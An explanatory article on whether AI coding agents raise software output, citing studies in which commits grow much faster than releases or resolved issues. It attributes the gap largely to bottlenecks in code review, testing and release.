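But the completion rate doesn't measure how long review took. A researcher might leave an agent alone for three hours, then spend another hour reading its code and repeating part of the experiment before trusting the result, and the task would still count as completed unaided. It would not count if the researcher had instead spent two minutes correcting the agent halfway through, even though that might have saved more time.

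The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found at least one such intervention in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may be the ones that take longest to check.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that coding agents improved productivity but harmed understanding. If developers understand the code less well, fixing it months later may use up some of the time the agent saved, because they first have to learn how it works.

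## What happens to the savings when colleagues must review the work

Developers can write much more code but finish only a little more software if review, testing and release don't speed up as much as writing does. Two large studies from 2026 report this pattern, one among developers on the code-hosting site GitHub and the other inside several hundred firms.

### From commits to releases

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They estimate that AI tools together raised commits by 180%, but raised the number of projects a developer worked on by only 50% and releases by only 30%.

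The event study matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI in 2025 were probably using it privately. The estimates below are for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial burst of experimenting had died down.

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
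| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate | +30% |

The totals add estimates for people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 to estimates for people who adopted agents in 2025, so nobody in the study went from no AI to a 180% gain. The total for releases also has no separate estimate for autonomous agents, which cannot publish releases themselves. Without those agents, the drop is still steep, from 145% more commits to 30% more releases.

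These are averages of each developer's percentage change, so a hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to three counts as much as a professional who goes from 20 to 60. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. The rise in lines of code deserves the least weight, because agents tend to write wordier code.

Developers may also adopt a new tool just as they get busier, which would make the tool look more useful than it is. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by running the same analysis on two tools without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits. Commits rose by a lasting 23% after developers adopted Docker, which packages software to run the same way on different machines. A bias of that size would explain little of the 109% rise in commits with interactive agents. It would matter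 more for the 20% rise in releases, although the two comparison tools had much smaller effects than the AI tools at every stage.

### Why extra code adds so little

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. How much of a gain at one stage reaches the next depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At zero, extra code is useless without extra human effort, while at one or above, enough extra code could raise output without limit. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25.

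Here is an invented example with a single stage, where code and human effort have equal weight and human effort stays fixed:

Y = (0.5·X^−3 + 0.5)^(−1/3)

X is the amount of code that reaches the stage, and Y is the output that leaves it. Both equal 1 before AI. The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1)/0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. Doubling X raises Y by 21%. Unlimited X raises Y by only 26%, because the first term falls to zero and the human term does not change.

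If the work then goes through a second stage of the same kind, the 21% gain shrinks to 9%, and a third stage reduces it to 4%. With twice the code and 10% more human effort, output at the first stage rises by 32%, which is more than unlimited code alone could achieve. A tool that makes reviewers slightly faster could therefore do more for a firm than one that doubles the speed of writing.

Demirer and colleagues got the estimate of 0.25 by fitting the model to the shrinkage they had observed. The model assumes that limited human effort causes this shrinkage, so the estimate is not separate evidence that people are the bottleneck. The model also holds effort at the later stages fixed, whereas a real team can move people from writing to reviewing.

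The stages are also a simplification. A post on the blog muratbuffalo objects that software development is not a conveyor belt, since a single commit routinely alters fifty files, though it still describes the model as useful for showing where coordination slows things down. The number of releases is an especially awkward measure, because a team that publishes on the first of every month could put twice as many features into each release without releasing more often.

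### What happened inside firms

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) looked for the bottleneck by comparing firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. They used the firms' records from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The records cover coding, review and the issues that teams resolve. An issue counts as resolved only when the finished code is in use.

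Chen and Stratton revised their paper on 14 November. Woodruff (2026) reports in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that, in the new version, coding agents raised lines of code by 44% and pull requests by 36%. Resolved issues rose by 13.7%, which Chen and Stratton call borderline. Pull requests took 56% longer to get approval and drew 39% more comments.

The August version had given a bleaker picture.

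| | August version | November version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Data run until | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Review time | +49% | +56% |
| Resolved issues | No significant rise; above 12% ruled out | +13.7%, borderline |

News reports on the August version, such as Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), turned "no significant rise" into no rise. The French article *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code* goes further and claims that the review bottleneck entirely cancelled the time saved on writing. The August results did not show this, because they were compatible with a rise of up to 12%. The November estimate is above 12%, but its data run five months longer and cover a different set of firms, so better agents or the changed sample could explain the difference.

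If the new estimate is right, a bit more than a third of the gain in pull requests carried through to finished work. That fits the view that savings shrink at later stages much better than the view that review erases them. But the result is borderline, so the true effect could be close to zero.

In the August version, Chen and Stratton also checked whether teams with AI took on bigger issues, which would make issue counts misleading. They used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time.

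### Where the labour went

Woodruff reports that firms put an estimated 23% less labour into coding after adopting agents and 43% more into review. Whether a person saves time overall depends on how much of their job is review. If the same percentages applied to everyone, a developer who used to spend 20 hours a week coding and five reviewing would save time overall, with about 4.5 fewer hours of coding and 2.2 more of review. A senior engineer who used to code for 10 hours and review for 15 would work longer, with 2.3 fewer hours of coding and 6.5 more of review.

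The number of issues resolved is a better guide for the firm as a whole. In the August version, Chen and Stratton found no clear change in how many engineers firms employed, though the estimate was imprecise. If the same engineers work the same hours and resolve 13.7% more issues of the same size, each issue takes about 12% less labour. Unlike METR's result, this figure includes colleagues' review.

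Waiting time can grow much faster than labour. Review labour rose by 43% while the number of pull requests rose by 36%. If both figures cover the same work, labour per pull request rose by only about 6%, compared with a 56% rise in time to approval. This calculation is rough and depends on how Chen and Stratton estimated labour, but the gap is large.

Queues can easily produce a gap like this. In the textbook model of a queue with one reviewer and random arrivals, if a reviewer who is busy 75% of the time gets 10% more work, the average wait grows by 57%.

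Hiring more reviewers may not shorten the queue quickly, because new employees need time to learn the code. Woodruff reports that people already familiar with the code did about 83% of the reviews.

### How much of the shrinkage comes from review?

Neither study randomized adoption. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of adoption depends heavily on how long firms spend on security checks, legal approval and pilots, which need not be related to their growth. That is plausible, but a firm might also adopt agents because it has a backlog, which could itself lengthen reviews. Woodruff adds that firms willing to pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most.

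*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers before and after their open-source projects began using agents. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But the same thing happened among 228 developers in projects without agents, so the change was probably part of a wider trend rather than an effect of the agents. At the Jellyfish firms, by contrast, reviews became slower and drew more comments. Pressure on reviewers may therefore affect paid teams and open-source projects differently.

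Testing is another possible bottleneck, since a change that fails its tests would be held up even if a colleague could review it immediately. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* cites an analysis of 28 million workflows by CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests for software teams. Total activity rose by 59%, but for the median team, activity on the main body of code fell by 7%. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest rate in five years. These figures don't isolate the effect of AI.

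Octopus Deploy, which sells software for releasing code, argues that studies blaming review often fail to count changes that have not yet reached users. If a firm releases in large batches, faster review moves the queue from before approval to after it. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, and the argument applies less to Chen and Stratton, who count work as finished only when the code is in use. But a firm could still speed up review and see no gain because a later step delays the work.

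Some of the shrinkage may have causes other than bottlenecks inside firms. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps on the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store since mid-2025, with a milder rise on Google Play and little change on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps did not reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to discover them. Faster coding also might not lead a firm to release more if it has nothing else that customers want, however quickly its reviewers work.

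### Faults and unwanted submissions

Counts of releases or resolved issues don't distinguish good work from bad, so they could overstate the gains if more faults reach users. Woodruff reports that Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer after firms adopted agents, with the estimate showing a slight decrease. Together with the extra comments, this suggests that reviewers were catching many of the additional faults.

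Some of that work goes back to the author. The August version found that a larger share of code changes needed revision after review, so the time an author saves on the first draft can overstate the total saving.

Bug reports are also a crude measure of what happens later, because they don't show how serious a fault was or how long it took to fix. The study has no data on outages. Woodruff mentions that one engineer Chen and Stratton interviewed blamed AI-written code for outages. The engineer's company now requires senior approval for any AI-generated code, which puts even more work on its most experienced people. This is one case from 21 interviews, so it is weak evidence of how common such outages are.

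Open-source projects have a harder problem because anyone can submit code to them. A stranger using an AI agent can produce a pull request in minutes, and a maintainer must then judge its quality. Scientific American reports that low-quality AI submissions are taking up core developers' time at some projects. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have found that engineers inside companies also spend time helping colleagues finish incomplete work built with AI.

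Some maintainers have responded by not reviewing certain pull requests at all. The blog post *the final bottleneck* describes how the open-source project Pi automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't already trust. This protects the maintainers, but it also wastes useful changes from unknown contributors. Neither a count of submitted pull requests nor a contributor's own estimate of time saved would show that loss.

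### Can AI do the reviewing?

Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer and colleagues expect better AI to ease the human bottlenecks. So far people remain heavily involved, even at companies that build the models. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. That share includes help with writing as well as review, and it doesn't measure the hours people spent.

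In the November version of Chen and Stratton's paper, 79% of firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviews and wrote most of the comments. Jellyfish's *The Real Impact of AI Code Review Agents* found that at the average company using these tools, AI reviewers appeared on 22% of code reviews. People responded to 56% of the AI's reviews, and only 18% of the AI's reviews seemed to lead to a change in the code. Reading the other 82% also took some time, although a review that finds nothing wrong can still be useful.

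When AI only comments on a change, a colleague must still approve it, so a company can save more labour by letting AI approve some changes. Assembled's *Code review bottlenecks* describes one company's attempt. The company began with changes that affected only tests, which was safe but made little difference because there were just a handful each week. It then built a system for low-risk changes in which two models from different developers separately review each pull request before the system decides whether to approve it.

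Woodruff reports that in Chen and Stratton's simulation, software output rises by 58% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its current pace. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341%. Five-year forecasts of this kind deserve little confidence, but the gap between the two results gives managers a strong reason to push for faster approval. Woodruff worries that they could get it by having people approve changes they don't understand. Approval times would fall just as they would with better review, and the firm might not discover the difference until months later, when someone has to fix the faults.
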